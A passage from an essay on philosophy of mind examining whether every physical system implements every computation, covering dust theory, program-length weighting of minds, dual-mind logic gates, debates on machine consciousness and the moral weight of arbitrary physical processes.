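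Lanier chose Ralph to make the meteor data come out as a brain, so Ralph, like the rock's map to WordStar, has to supply most of the information. A test for computers that limited the length of the map would therefore reject the meteor shower and accept a laptop, contrary to Lanier's claim that any such test would find computers everywhere. This objection doesn't affect Moravec's view, because he accepts any interpretation.

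### Do the states have to cause one another?

The most common reply to dust theory is that the scattered events don't cause one another. In the second step of the novel's argument, each processor's output depends on the message it received. In the dust, however, the event that stands for the Copy saying "four" has no influence on the event that stands for "five". Chalmers discusses dust clouds in *Reality+* (2022). According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Information, computation, and reality* (2022), a review of the book, he sets the same requirements there as in his earlier papers, so a sequence of states isn't enough.

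Egan answers that causality is nothing more than correlations between states. If that is right, the dust has causal structure wherever its states are suitably correlated, and the reply he is answering assumes a kind of causation that doesn't exist.

Chrisley's objection to Putnam applies here too, since a mere correlation doesn't distinguish the dropped stone from the twitch, although a fuller account of the correlations might. The more serious difficulty is that the dust states are not correlated in the ordinary sense. Suppose someone goes through a telephone directory and circles a 3, then a 1, then a 4, until the circled digits match the opening digits of π. The directory's digits are not correlated with π, because the match comes from the choice of which digits to circle, and a different choice could have produced any other sequence. Even a philosopher who thinks that causation is just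 regularity wants the regularity to hold in all cases of a given kind, not only in those picked to fit.

A dust theorist can still drop the causal requirement and insist that a match of states is enough for experience, however the match comes about. The causal reply doesn't refute this position, but it shows that the first two steps don't support it, because both kept the causal links.

### The argument from order

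Egan wrote that he took dust theory "not very seriously", although he had not yet heard a convincing refutation on purely logical grounds. He objects on empirical grounds that if every arrangement of the dust that contained observers were real, observers in chaotic surroundings would vastly outnumber those in a world with uniform laws. Our world is far more orderly than lasting observers require. He wrote the novel's ending partly to express this dissatisfaction. Geoff Smith (2000) had made the same argument in *Re: Permutation City*, a mailing-list message, calling it a "very simple" probabilistic disproof.

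Suppose the next moment of somebody's experience consists of k bits, and every string of k bits follows the present moment somewhere in the dust. If only one of these strings agrees with the laws of nature and all count equally, the next moment has a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of being orderly. For k = 20 this is about one in a million, and the chance of ten orderly moments in a row is 1 in 2²⁰⁰, about one in 10⁶⁰. A glance round a room probably takes in far more than 20 bits. If 2ʲ of the strings are orderly instead of one, the chance is 1 in 2ᵏ⁻ʲ, which is still tiny unless j is close to k.

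One reply is that only observers with orderly experiences can ask why their experience is orderly. This accounts for some of the order, because a person needs working memories to notice anything. It doesn't explain why the wallpaper keeps its colour or the planets keep their orbits, since someone could think coherently while both changed at random.

A better reply is to question the counting. If there are infinitely many readings of the dust, then both the orderly and the chaotic continuations may be infinite, and the claim that most are chaotic has no meaning until we say how to weigh them. Giving equal weight to every string of bits seems natural, but dust theory doesn't require it, and a dust theorist can try a different weighting.

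### Weighting minds by program length

Moravec had proposed one in 1998. He observed that we come across the number 5 more often than 53783425456, because more digits have to come out right for the larger number. In the same way, he argued, we exist in many worlds but are most likely to find ourselves in the simplest. He repeated the idea in July 1999 in *Alternate deductive route to the existence of all universes*, a message to the everything-list, a mailing list about the idea that all possible universes exist. The list's founder, Wei Dai, and another contributor, Hal Finney, developed a more exact version based on the universal distribution, which Ray Solomonoff had introduced in the 1960s as a general method of prediction.

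To define this distribution, imagine that a computer runs a program whose bits come from tossing a coin. A particular program of 100 bits comes up with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The weight of a string x is the probability that the computer prints x:

m(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p that print x

Since each extra bit halves a program's contribution, the shortest programs usually account for most of a string's weight. Finney and Dai proposed treating a moment of experience as a string and letting its weight determine how likely one is to find oneself having that experience.

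A program can print the reader's present experience by simulating the universe from its laws, finding the reader's brain at the right time and place, and reading the experience from it. It could also read the experience from a rock. The address is short in either case, since a few hundred bits are enough to pick out one atom among 10⁸⁰. But the rule for reading the rock has to contain the experience, just as the map from the rock to a large automaton had to contain the automaton. If the rule for brains takes a million bits and the rule for the rock takes a billion, the rock's contribution is smaller by a factor of two to the power of 999 million. So although rocks host minds on this view, nobody should expect to be one of those minds.

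The weighting also makes chaotic futures less likely than orderly ones. Suppose a short program produces a person's experiences so far and continues according to the laws of nature. A rival program does the same up to the present moment and then prints k arbitrary bits. The k extra bits divide its weight by 2ᵏ, but there are 2ᵏ such rivals, so the two factors cancel. The rivals also need an instruction to switch and the number of the moment when they switch. If the person has lived through a billion moments, it usually takes about 30 bits to specify one of them. Chaos at the next moment is therefore about a billion times less likely than order, however large k is, even before we count the instruction.

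The physicist Markus Müller turned an idea of this kind into a formal theory in *Law without Law* (2020). He postulates that an observer's present state alone determines the chances of what the observer will see next, and that universal induction, the method of prediction based on Solomonoff's distribution, gives those chances. The theory starts with observers rather than matter and doesn't assume an external world. Müller proves that, in the long run, observers will very probably see what looks like an external world with simple probabilistic laws.

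One weakness of the weighting is that, like Millhouse's measure of simplicity, it depends on the choice of programming language. The choice matters little over a long run of predictions but can matter a great deal for a single moment. It is also unclear why program length should affect which mind one is likely to be. Preferring simpler theories is a sensible rule for choosing what to believe, but if every reading of the dust is equally real, a person in a chaotic world has experiences just as vivid as anyone else's. The weighting is then an extra postulate about minds, and Müller openly adopts it as one.

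Moravec also concluded from his own version that consciousness continues after the brain fails. While we live, he thought, the simplest continuation of our experience is one in which the laws of nature still hold, but when the brain fails, the simplest continuation must lie in some other world. This requires the further assumption that every experience has a successor, which doesn't follow from the universal distribution, since some programs stop.

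Program length may even count against the computational view of mind that led to dust theory. *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?*, a web post on Solomonoff's method, divides a theory of one's own observations into a model of physics, a pointer to a place in it, and a "phenomenal bridge", a rule that turns what is happening there into an experience. If experience depends on a physical quantity, such as the electromagnetic field in the brain, the bridge only has to refer to that quantity. If experience depends on computation, the bridge may have to describe how logic gates arise from circuits, machine code from logic gates, and so on through every layer of the program. The physical bridge would then be shorter and get more weight.

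The post's author finds this conclusion hard to accept and suspects that a simple definition of implementation would make all those layers unnecessary, but doesn't know of one. A commenter adds that if someone kept moving from one kind of hardware to another, the physical bridge would need a new rule each time, while the computational bridge would not. This won't persuade someone who expects experience to change with the hardware, because on that view the extra rules describe real differences.

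### Contradictory minds in one computer

In the preprint *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?* (2023), the physicist Ovidiu Cristinel Stoica applies a similar count to ordinary computers. Stoica considers a program that keeps its input in memory on a machine whose clock never returns to an earlier reading. Each possible input then leads to its own sequence of states, and no two sequences share a state. If we swap the labels of two sequences from beginning to end, every transition still follows the program, so we can reinterpret a run on one input as a run on any other. The input plays the same role as the dial in Chalmers's construction.

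He illustrates this with coins. Two friends want to share three 5-cent coins, two 10-cent coins and a 25-cent coin equally. A program marks each coin + or − according to who gets it and adds up the signed values, so a total of 0 means a fair division. Stoica runs it only on the division that gives one friend everything, which totals 60. We can reread this run as a check of the division in which that friend gets only the 25 and one 5 by subtracting twice the value of each coin that changes sides: 60 − 10 − 10 − 20 − 20 = 0. A similar subtraction works for each of the other 62 divisions. Stoica concludes that the computer checked all 64 at once, in encrypted form.

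But the rule for rereading the total contains the values of the coins and adds them up, so the work that the computer supposedly did in secret happens in the rule. Stoica anticipates this objection and replies that the rule applies directly to the result, without undoing the first calculation and running a second one. That is true, but applying the rule still requires the additions. He also notes that extracting every result takes time proportional to the number of divisions, which is what one would expect if the computer had not done the work.

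From such cases he argues that an AI with a mind would have many contradictory minds. If it is thinking of seven and is reminded of Snow White under one reading, it is thinking of three and is reminded of d'Artagnan under another. The same would apply to a human brain if minds were computations. He then asks readers to consider their own beliefs, which are fairly consistent. If minds were computations, those with wildly inconsistent beliefs would be exponentially more numerous, even among minds that remembered reading his paper, so a reader would almost certainly have one. This applies the argument from order to the contents of a mind at one time. Stoica concludes that the reader's mind is not a computation.

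The count again depends on giving every reading equal weight. Stoica defends this by saying that any of the minds can be relabelled as any other, so none is special. But some relabellings need far longer rules than others, and weighting by program length would favour the readings with short rules. One could also refuse to count the extra readings. Chalmers would require the reread total in the coin example to have its own region of memory, which it lacks because it depends on both the stored total and the stored signs. Stoica answers that if a machine had to share the structure of whatever it computed, no universal computer could exist, because a universal computer can simulate machines built differently from itself. But a laptop that simulates another machine keeps a record of each of that machine's parts, and it can find and change each record separately. One can require this much structure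 without ruling out universal computers.

Stoica says that people can only carry out his test on themselves, because conversation would never reveal other people's inconsistent minds. He also considers an AI that applies the test, finds its beliefs consistent, and wrongly concludes that it isn't a computation. He replies that an AI is a computation by design and so has no mind like ours, but the test was supposed to support that conclusion. If the test gives the wrong answer for a consistent computer program, it can't show that its human readers aren't computations.

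## What follows for computational functionalism and for machine minds

Stoica concludes that minds are not computations, while dust theorists conclude that minds are everywhere. Both are responding to a conflict among three claims:

1. Implementing the right computation is enough for having a mind.
2. Nearly every physical system implements nearly every computation.
3. Rocks do not have minds like ours.

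One can hold any two of these claims together, but not all three if "computation" covers the same machines in each. Chalmers largely grants the second claim for inputless automata, but avoids the conflict by holding that a mind needs a combinatorial-state automaton (CSA), which a rock does not implement.

Putnam, Searle and Bishop give up computational sufficiency, so they need another explanation of why brains have minds. Searle allowed in 1980 that a machine could think if its causal powers matched those of a brain, but did not say which powers matter. One can also give up sufficiency and remain a functionalist. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes at least five varieties of functionalism, each tied to a different level of organisation, and notes that not all functionalist theories are purely computational. But a functionalist of any variety still has to say which groupings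 of physical states count, because if any grouping is allowed, a rock has any organisation we like.

Chalmers and others who tighten the definition of implementation reject unlimited pancomputationalism. They need a definition that excludes rocks, includes brains and does not assume that we already know which things have minds. Every limit proposed so far on the mapping between physical and computational states has drawbacks. Dust theorists accept that rocks have minds, and have to explain why our experience is so orderly.

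### Schweizer's bucket

Schweizer gives up sufficiency but keeps the computational theory of mind. He supposes that cognitive scientists eventually confirm some version of the language of thought, Jerry Fodor's proposal that thinking consists of operations on sentence-like symbols in the brain. A bucket of water would implement the same system of symbols, but he thinks this is a problem for the theory only if sufficiency is true.

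He finds the idea of a sufficient condition for having a mind strange by the standards of other sciences. Geologists have no exact condition that makes a mass of rock a tectonic plate, and biologists have none that makes a mass of cells a brain. He thinks minds are similar, because cognitive abilities vary by degrees from amoebas through molluscs to apes, with no natural place to draw a line. In his view, Searle and most of Searle's opponents mistakenly treat being a mind as an intrinsic property that a piece of matter either has or lacks.

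Schweizer requires a theory of the ability to converse in English to have real sentences as its inputs and outputs, just as a model of a Coke machine must take real coins and give out real Coke. The theory's inner states must lie on the causal path that neuroscientists find between hearing a question and answering it. This rules out mappings that use cosmic rays striking the skull or the spin of electrons in the skull.

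Such a theory makes predictions that can fail. If state A comes next in the formal system, and the mapping pairs A with a certain neural state, then the brain should go into that neural state next. The theory should also predict how the person will answer a new question. If these predictions succeed, Schweizer's advocate can agree with the critic that the bucket has a mapping too, and reply that this does the theory no harm.

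These requirements also block Putnam's argument that functionalism reduces to behaviourism, because devices that give the same answers can have different internal causal paths. They resemble the conditions that Chalmers and Piccinini place on implementation, but Schweizer places them on explanations and denies that they separate real implementations from false ones.

His standard is demanding in another way. Neuroscientists say that a circuit controlling the eye muscles integrates signals about the eye's velocity to produce signals about its position, but they usually don't say what steps the circuit follows. Schweizer points out that such explanations, which he thinks are common, don't satisfy even the simple mapping account, because they give no intermediate states to map.

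Schweizer's position is close to what *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (2025) calls weak computationalism, the thesis that any adequate scientific theory of cognition will be computational. He is more cautious, though, because he leaves it to future research whether a computational theory of mind will succeed. The preprint treats Putnam's argument as a threat to strong computationalism, the thesis that minds are computations.

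Schweizer's proposal works best for abilities. An AI that could do everything a person can do would have the relevant abilities, whatever program it ran, and a wall would not. Pain is harder to explain this way. A completely paralysed person may be in pain without showing any ability, and whether they are in pain doesn't depend on what anybody wants to explain. Schweizer also concedes that his requirements may leave several mappings of the same brain. That is tolerable if the mappings are tools for prediction, but not if one of them has to determine what the person feels.

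### Counting cards

Curtis-Trudel accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that everything implements everything, but denies that this makes claims about computation empty. He starts from an example by the logician Gottlob Frege. If someone hands you a pile of playing cards and asks for its number, you don't know whether to count cards or packs. The same pile is fifty-two cards, four suits and one pack, and we could get many other numbers by counting half-cards, quarter-cards or other units. This doesn't make counting pointless, because the question normally makes clear what to count.

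In his account of implementation, a labelling scheme does the same job by grouping physical conditions into types and assigning a formal value to each type. Putnam's recipe makes a rock implement every automaton only by using a new scheme for each one. Once we fix a scheme, a claim about which automaton the rock implements can be false. For example, the rock does not implement the machine with Start, Tick and Tock under the scheme for the alternator.

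Suppose a laptop takes four times as long to sort a list that is twice as long, and we explain this by saying it uses selection sort. Mergesort, a faster method, would take only a little more than twice as long, so the explanation seems to fail if the laptop also implements mergesort under some scheme. Curtis-Trudel replies that engineers have good reasons to use one scheme. They design current chips so that voltages near 0 form one type and voltages around 2 or 3 form another, and under that scheme the laptop can run selection sort without running mergesort. Similarly, a scheme for the visual system groups conditions by features such as the firing rates of neurons, so a rock, which has no neurons, computes nothing under that scheme.

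Curtis-Trudel does not claim that nature privileges these schemes. Scientists may choose a scheme for its predictive success, but also for its familiarity or mathematical elegance. This is a plausible account of how scientists use the word "compute", but he does not offer it as a defence of computational sufficiency.

Anyone who wants to combine the two has to say which scheme matters for having a mind. If any scheme will do, the rock has every mind again. If the scheme that suits the present context matters, then whether an animal is in pain depends on the interests of the people discussing it. Two laboratories with different interests could disagree about the same animal at the same moment and both be right. "Fifty-two" and "one" can both be correct for the cards because there is no further fact to settle, but the animal is either in pain or it isn't. One could answer that a certain scheme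 is right in every context, but that requires the general condition on mappings that Chalmers was looking for, and it makes the reference to context unnecessary.

The same difficulty affects machines. Curtis-Trudel considers the possibility that schemes suited to brains do not apply to digital computers, and vice versa. He thinks scientists can usually avoid confusion by saying which scheme they use. But if a scheme based on neurons were used as a test for minds, it would exclude every computer for the same reason it excludes rocks, so the choice of scheme would settle in advance whether computers can have minds.

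### Two minds in one device

Even if a good condition on implementation keeps rocks from implementing minds, a single device could still have two minds if Shagrir is right about his electrical gate. That gate computes AND if the line between 0 and 1 is at 5 volts, and OR if the line is at 2.5. He describes another gate that computes AND with the line at either voltage. It emits more than 5 volts if both inputs are above 5, less than 2.5 if either input is below 2.5, and between 2.5 and 5 volts otherwise.

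If both inputs to this second gate are 3 volts, it might emit 3 volts. With the line between 0 and 1 set at 5 volts, the inputs and output are all 0, and with the line at 2.5 they are all 1. A device built from such gates could therefore be two copies of one machine in different states at the same time. If that machine were enough for a mind, one copy might see a ball as wholly red while the other saw it as wholly blue. An engineer could also alternate the two kinds of gate in a row of four, which would compute AND four times with the line at 5, and AND, OR, AND, OR with the line at 2.5.

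Shagrir admits that he has no proof that minds could share a device in this way, partly because nobody knows what sort of automaton a mind requires. He also does not discuss a limit on his examples, which is that no gate can compute NOT under both lines. An input of 3 volts is a 0 under one line and a 1 under the other, so the output would have to be both above 5 volts and below 2.5. One of his examples, a gate meant to compute XOR with the line at 5 and NAND (the opposite of AND) with the line at 2.5, fails in the same way. If the inputs are 3 and 6 volts, XOR requires an output above 5 and NAND requires one below 2.5. This matters because a circuit built only from ANDs and ORs cannot even compute parity. Changing an input of such a circuit from 0 to 1 never changes an output from 1 to 0, as parity sometimes requires.

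Shagrir allows for gates with more levels, and a fourth level solves the problem. Let the levels be 0 to 2.5 volts, 2.5 to 5, 5 to 7.5, and 7.5 to 10. One machine reads a 1 in either of the top two levels. The other reads a 1 in the second or fourth level. Each voltage now records a separate bit for each machine, so an engineer can combine any two gates. The second machine's 1 is a disjunctive state, but its rule can be stated in one line and holds for every input.

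A device like this resembles a cable carrying two telephone calls at once, which makes two minds in one device seem less strange and more like Chalmers's computer running two AI programs. But Shagrir thinks the extra mind is still a problem for sufficiency, because it would be deluded and have no effect on anything. For instance, if the device's arm responds only to the first machine's bits, the second mind could decide to raise the arm and be wrong about why it rose.

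One could count only the most detailed automaton that a system implements. Scheutz had proposed comparing machines with a system's "characteristic" automaton, which captures its whole causal structure for a given grouping of its states. For Shagrir's first gate, this automaton would be a gate with three values instead of two. Shagrir replies that tying minds only to characteristic automata would be ad hoc, since a person would then no longer count as having a mind if some of her neurons turned out to have three stable levels.

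### Computers, walls and brains

If unlimited pancomputationalism is true, an AI system implements the computation of a mind, but so does a wall. A test for machine consciousness could then not rely on whether a system implements that computation. Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) assumed computational functionalism as a working hypothesis and assessed AI systems for properties drawn from scientific theories of consciousness. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, describe the general strategy as picking a property that would matter to consciousness and checking whether a system has it. The check is informative only if some systems can lack the property. Researchers who use the strategy therefore need a stricter notion of implementation than the simple mapping account, whether or not they state one.

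*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classifies objections to machine consciousness and places the triviality problem among those about physical organisation and implementation. It says that someone who knew the right mapping could in principle connect a monitor to a rock and display the correct picture, then gives the usual reply that implementation also requires the right counterfactuals.

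The triviality arguments apply equally to brains. If a wall implements the computation of a mind, then implementing that computation cannot explain why a brain has a mind. If the arguments succeed, they remove one reason for attributing minds to computers and one explanation of our own minds, but they do not show that computers lack minds. A chip is a physical object, and it might or might not have whatever physical feature gives a brain its mind.

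To conclude that brains have minds and computers don't, one needs a further premise identifying a feature that minds require and computers lack. Searle appeals to the brain's causal powers. In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto appeal to metabolism and self-organisation, and they leave open the possibility of artificial consciousness. Both premises may be true, but Putnam's theorem supports neither.

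### Lerchner's mapmaker

*The Abstraction Fallacy* (Lerchner, 2026) argues that running a program cannot make an AI system conscious. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind but says his findings do not represent the company's views (PPC Land, *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious*, 2026). His argument begins with the simple mapping account. A transistor settles at 5 volts as a matter of physics. Treating all the slightly different conditions near 5 volts as a single symbol, "1", is a further step, which he calls alphabetisation. He thinks only a subject with experiences, whom he calls the mapmaker, can take this step.

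Lerchner takes the abstract states in such a mapping to be concepts, and he thinks concepts come from experience, as the concept of red comes from seeing red things. In his view, computation therefore depends on consciousness, which arises from certain kinds of physical process, and functionalists who try to derive consciousness from computation have the order backwards.

He argues that a mechanism needs a mapmaker because its states can be mapped in many ways. One sequence of voltages could be a melody, the same melody backwards, a series of share prices or noise, depending on the mapping. This claim is much weaker than Putnam's, and part of it doesn't threaten functionalism. If two mappings merely give different names to the same voltage states, a functionalist will count them as one computation, as when we swap "true" and "false" on a gate. But reading the voltages as noise groups them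 more finely or coarsely, which changes the pattern and raises the same difficulty as Shagrir's gates.

Lerchner's argument therefore depends mostly on the premise that abstract states are concepts in somebody's mind. A functionalist will deny this on the grounds that Odd's place in the parity machine's table is enough to define it, so a light switch can be in that state even if nobody has ever thought of odd numbers. The premise is close to Searle's claim that computation depends on an observer, and one can reject it while accepting everything Lerchner writes about voltages.

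Lerchner also argues that a symbol's content plays no causal role in a computer. A logic gate switches because its voltage crosses a threshold, not because anything is in pain. But a neuron fires because the voltage across its membrane crosses a threshold, so the same reasoning would seem to imply that pain plays no causal role in the brain. He avoids this result by holding that for an organism "subjective experience is a given", because of its metabolism and physical constitution. This is the further premise that favours brains. He does not restrict it to biology, since he accepts that an artificial system with the right physical dynamics could be conscious.

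He adds that if running a program gave a chip experiences, the chip would have to be capable of them because of its material alone, whichever program it ran. That doesn't follow, because different programs make different transistors switch at different times and so produce different physical activity in the same chip. One kind of activity might be conscious and another not, much as the same brain can be awake or under anaesthetic.

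Bishop and Nasuto think earlier writers anticipated most of Lerchner's argument, beginning with Alfred Korzybski's remark in 1933 that the map is not the territory. They extend the argument to accounts like Piccinini's, which tie computation to physical mechanisms. They object that even on these accounts somebody has to choose which states to distinguish, where the system ends and how to map it, and that the physical facts alone don't determine those choices. This objection proves too much, because the same reasoning would make metabolism depend on an observer. A biologist who describes a metabolism also chooses where the organism ends and which molecules to count as the same kind.

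### Replies to Lerchner

Ma and Kanai make a similar point about the heart, which we can describe as a pump, a gland or an electrical oscillator, though describing it doesn't create it. They agree with Lerchner that labels depend on an observer. Calling a voltage "1" is a convention, but once an engineer has specified the voltage ranges, whether a voltage in one of them opens the next gate is a fact about the device.

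They propose two conditions that any computational property must meet if it is to matter to consciousness. First, the property must survive relabelling, as a triangle's angles stay the same when we rotate the axes. Second, it must belong to a system whose variables constrain one another, and this must show in how the system responds to interventions. They don't claim that meeting both conditions is sufficient for consciousness. The clock and dial satisfied Chalmers's strong conditionals, but they fail the second condition because neither affects the other.

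*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) similarly argues that although we can map a rock onto the states of a mind, the rock is not physically organised to update those states as the mind would. The preprint also answers the objection that a simulation is never the real thing, which Lerchner supports by noting that a processor simulating photosynthesis produces no glucose. It argues that this objection confuses a difference in substance with a difference in structure. A simulation fails to produce glucose because glucose is a substance, but the dispute is over whether consciousness is more like glucose or more like a structure.

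Ma and Kanai still need a way to choose the level of detail at which to describe a system. They favour measures that depend only on its dynamics. One is effective information, which reflects how clearly interventions on a system's state distinguish its next states. Another comes from integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness that counts only the level with the greatest cause-and-effect structure. Choosing a single level would prevent Shagrir's device from having two minds. But it would also revive his objection to relying on characteristic automata, because a small change in someone's neurons might change which level is best, and so alter or end their mind, even if their behaviour stayed exactly the same.

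## The moral weight of arbitrary physical processes

If ordinary matter hosts minds under some mapping, some of those minds are in pain, and anyone who wants to reduce pain has to decide whether those minds count morally. Brian Tomasik, who co-founded the Foundational Research Institute, a group that studied how to reduce suffering, accepts something close to the conclusion that Bishop calls absurd. In *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness* (2014), he treats consciousness as intrinsic to computation and every physical process as a computation, and he calls the result a kind of panpsychism.

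### Weighing every interpretation

In *How to Interpret a Physical System as a Mind*, an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik starts with five gas molecules. He assigns a meaning to each molecule's position at each of three successive moments, so that the gas goes through three configurations of a tiny Turing machine, much as Copeland's labels made the wall go through the states of a computer.

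Like Searle, Tomasik concludes that no objective fact determines which computation a system performs. But he then proposes to use every interpretation at once and give the better ones more weight:

value of a system = the sum, over all interpretations i, of V(c) × w(i)

Here c is the computation the system performs under interpretation i, V(c) is how good or bad that computation is, and w(i) is the weight of the interpretation. The weights for each system add up to 1.

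Tomasik would give simpler interpretations more weight. Like Millhouse, he measures simplicity by program length, and he suggests a weight proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length of the shortest program that turns a full description of the system into a description of the computation's states. Finney and Dai weighted observers by program length in a similar way. Tomasik would also give more weight to interpretations under which the transitions are reliable and the right counterfactuals hold.

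He does not make counterfactuals compulsory, because he shares Bishop's doubt that deleting a program's unused branches could make it less conscious.

Weights of this kind make little sense if pain is either there or not. Tomasik denies that there is a further fact, beyond the physics, about whether pain is present. He holds that only physics is fundamental and that "pain" is a name for certain physical processes, as "table" is a name for certain objects. Any big enough block of matter contains the shape of a table if we mentally carve it out, but nobody concludes from this that tables are not a matter of structure. We call a thing a table if that is a natural way to see it. The comparison answers Putnam and Searle only if pain, like being a table, involves nothing beyond physics and our ways of classifying it, and many of their readers would deny this.

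Tomasik points out that the rule 2⁻ᴷ can give trivial computations far more weight than minds. If we call everything before noon state 1 and everything after noon state 2, any process reliably implements a machine that changes state once. Suppose the map for this machine takes 100 bits and the map from a woman's brain to her mind takes a million. The trivial machine then gets 2⁹⁹⁹⁹⁰⁰ times as much weight, so her pain hardly affects the value of her brain unless the pain matters more than the trivial machine by a comparable factor. Tomasik allows that simple computations may have so little value that they don't dominate. He also considers accepting that they do dominate, since they occur throughout physics and minds like ours are rare.

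He looks for a middle course using Bayes's theorem, which would favour interpretations that are simple but still predict the system's exact physical behaviour. He concludes that for a system that runs long enough, this method would probably pick out the laws of physics. That is a reasonable answer to the question of what the system computes, but it does not mention minds.

### Johnson's bag of popcorn

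In *Why I think the Foundational Research Institute should rethink its approach*, Johnson (2017) asks the reader to imagine shaking a bag of popcorn. Under some contrived interpretation, the popcorn has simulated somebody being tortured, and under others it has not. Johnson asks whether the person who shook the bag tortured anyone. He thinks a computationalist can give no clear answer, because if no fact determines which computation took place, no fact determines how much suffering did either.

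Disagreements about suffering then cannot be resolved. Tomasik believes that many animals suffer. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also holds a computational view of consciousness, is confident that they do not, because they lack higher-order reasoning. Johnson expects even less agreement about artificial minds. He also thinks it is dangerous to believe both that we must eliminate suffering and that each of us has to define it, because together these views could justify anything.

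Tomasik can accept the inference, since he already denies that there is a deep fact about suffering. He and Johnson disagree about whether one can care about something that has no objective definition. Johnson thinks we can care about a thing only to the degree that we can define it objectively. This seems too strong, since people cared about their friends' pain long before anyone tried to define it. Max Daniel, then the institute's executive director, asked why vagueness should be a problem for suffering if it is not a problem for tables. Johnson replied that a word like "suffering" loses its meaning as we move away from its ordinary uses, and that the institute wanted to apply it to AI systems, simulated brains and video game characters. His reply has some force, because although everyone will give a burned child more weight than a bag of popcorn, people who disagree about how much weight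 to give a simulated brain can't settle the question by appealing to their weights.

Tomasik's partial answer is that good interpretations help us make predictions and bad ones don't. Identifying the thirst signals in a model of a dog's brain lets us predict that the dog will go to its water bowl, but identifying "thirst signals" among the molecules of a wall doesn't help us predict where the molecules will go next. This gives us a reason, beyond taste, to ignore the interpretation of the wall as a dog. But an interpretation can predict well without identifying anything that matters morally. In another of Tomasik's examples, reinforcement is defined as continuing to do something to a greater degree, and a falling ball satisfies the definition because it falls faster and faster. That interpretation is simple and predicts well, yet few people would think the ball's welfare is at stake.

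He also points out that other theories face the same problem. Someone who identifies pain with the firing of nerve fibres called C-fibres must say what counts as a C-fibre. If only structure matters, we can carve C-fibres out of muscle. If the right atoms must be in the right places, an animal with a different chemistry can't be in pain. Johnson's own alternative assumes that a mathematical object can represent each experience exactly, and he conjectures that the object's symmetry corresponds to how pleasant the experience is. Johnson admits that nobody yet knows whether this is right. Even if it is, somebody has to say which physical features of a brain determine the object.

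A paper quoted in the comments on Johnson's essay argues, by counting automata, that the counterfactual requirement limits a physical system to at most a vanishingly small fraction of the computations it could implement if we could rearrange its causal structure at will. Such a count might go as follows for a device with ten physical states and two possible inputs. Its transition table has twenty lines, each with one of ten possible next states, so there are 10²⁰ possible tables. The device's physical behaviour fixes one table, and renaming the states gives at most 3,628,800 versions of it. These are fewer than four in every hundred trillion of the possible tables, and a functionalist would count them all as the same machine.

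The paper concedes that this will not satisfy someone who wants each system to implement only one computation, or close to one, because the remaining number is still far too high. Even a tiny fraction of an enormous number of computations can easily include both one that implements a mind in pain and one that implements a mind at ease. A large system can also implement many smaller machines, as the rock with a clock and a dial does. One comment objects that the count treats a physical system as a digital automaton, which is hard to justify for a brain.

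### When the options come out equal

Suppose that every physical system hosts every mind and that all these minds count equally. A doctor can give a patient a painkiller or withhold it. If she withholds it, the patient's brain hosts a mind in pain under the usual interpretation and a mind enjoying a concert under another. If she gives it, the brain still hosts both minds, under different interpretations. The bed, the window and the painkiller also host both minds whichever she chooses. If the total value of all these minds is finite, it is the same for both options, and if it is infinite, the difference between the two totals is undefined.

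Counting only the difference the doctor makes doesn't help, because no system gains or loses a mind. She could not even add minds by breaking a rock in two, since each half was already a physical system. On these assumptions, the experiences an act causes never make it better than any other act.

Weighting the interpretations makes the options differ again, but the result then depends on the weights. Suppose the painkiller would prevent a pain of value −400, and the usual interpretation of the patient's brain has a weight of 0.9. Instead of giving the painkiller, the doctor could use the time to switch off a pump that stirs a large tank of water. This would prevent a trillion eddies, each of which matches a very simple pattern of aversion with a value of −0.001. The numbers are invented, and the table ignores all other interpretations.

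| Weight of the interpretation of each eddy | Badness prevented by the painkiller | Badness prevented by stopping the pump | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 360 | 1,000 | Stop the pump |
| 0.00000001 | 360 | 10 | Give the painkiller |

The two rows describe the same patient and the same water. The ranking changes because one weight is a hundred times smaller. Under the rule 2⁻ᴷ, that factor corresponds to less than seven bits of program length, and a different programming language could easily add or remove seven bits.

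Tomasik argues that contrived interpretations should rarely affect a decision like this. He imagines three identical software copies of a person, two in red rooms and one in a blue room, betting on a colour they can't see. Whatever the person decides, all three copies do. Under a contrived interpretation, a wall may also have had the same thoughts up to that moment, but the mapping fails at the next step, so the decision has no effect there. If our choices don't change the minds in walls in any predictable direction, we can leave those minds out of the comparison. The eddies are different, because stopping the pump predictably reduces their number. The serious difficulty for Tomasik's method therefore comes from very simple computations rather than the elaborate minds that Putnam's mappings attribute to rocks.

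### How many minds two copies make

Tomasik's weights add up to 1 for each system, so the total for the world also depends on how many systems there are. Suppose two identical brains are each in pain with a value of −400. Their total value is −400 if they count as one system and −800 if they count as two. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in identical states have two experiences or share one. He calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification.

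Bostrom argues for Duplication partly on ethical grounds. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, and torturing someone would be less wrong if an exact copy of the resulting brain state existed elsewhere. The universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible human brain state almost certainly exists somewhere whatever we do. Under Unification we could then never cause any pain, and Bostrom thinks we should reject a view with that consequence. Under Duplication, a new brain in pain adds another experience, even though the total is infinite either way. Duplication would not help the doctor if rocks hosted every mind, because her choice would then add nothing.

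Bostrom then asks when a second experience begins. He imagines a computer made of copper wires that runs the program of a mind, and an imaginary plane that divides every wire lengthwise, with no current crossing it. Drawing the plane changes nothing. Next, somebody puts insulation where the plane is, and finally moves the two halves far apart. The halves already work independently once the insulation is in place, so Bostrom concludes that the second experience begins then. Before that, a blockage in one half of a wire would have sent current through the other half. On his view, the number of experiences depends on what would have happened if a wire had been partly blocked, although the actual currents are the same with and without the insulation. This is hard to accept for anyone who holds Maudlin's supervenience thesis, that the same physical activity always brings the same experience.

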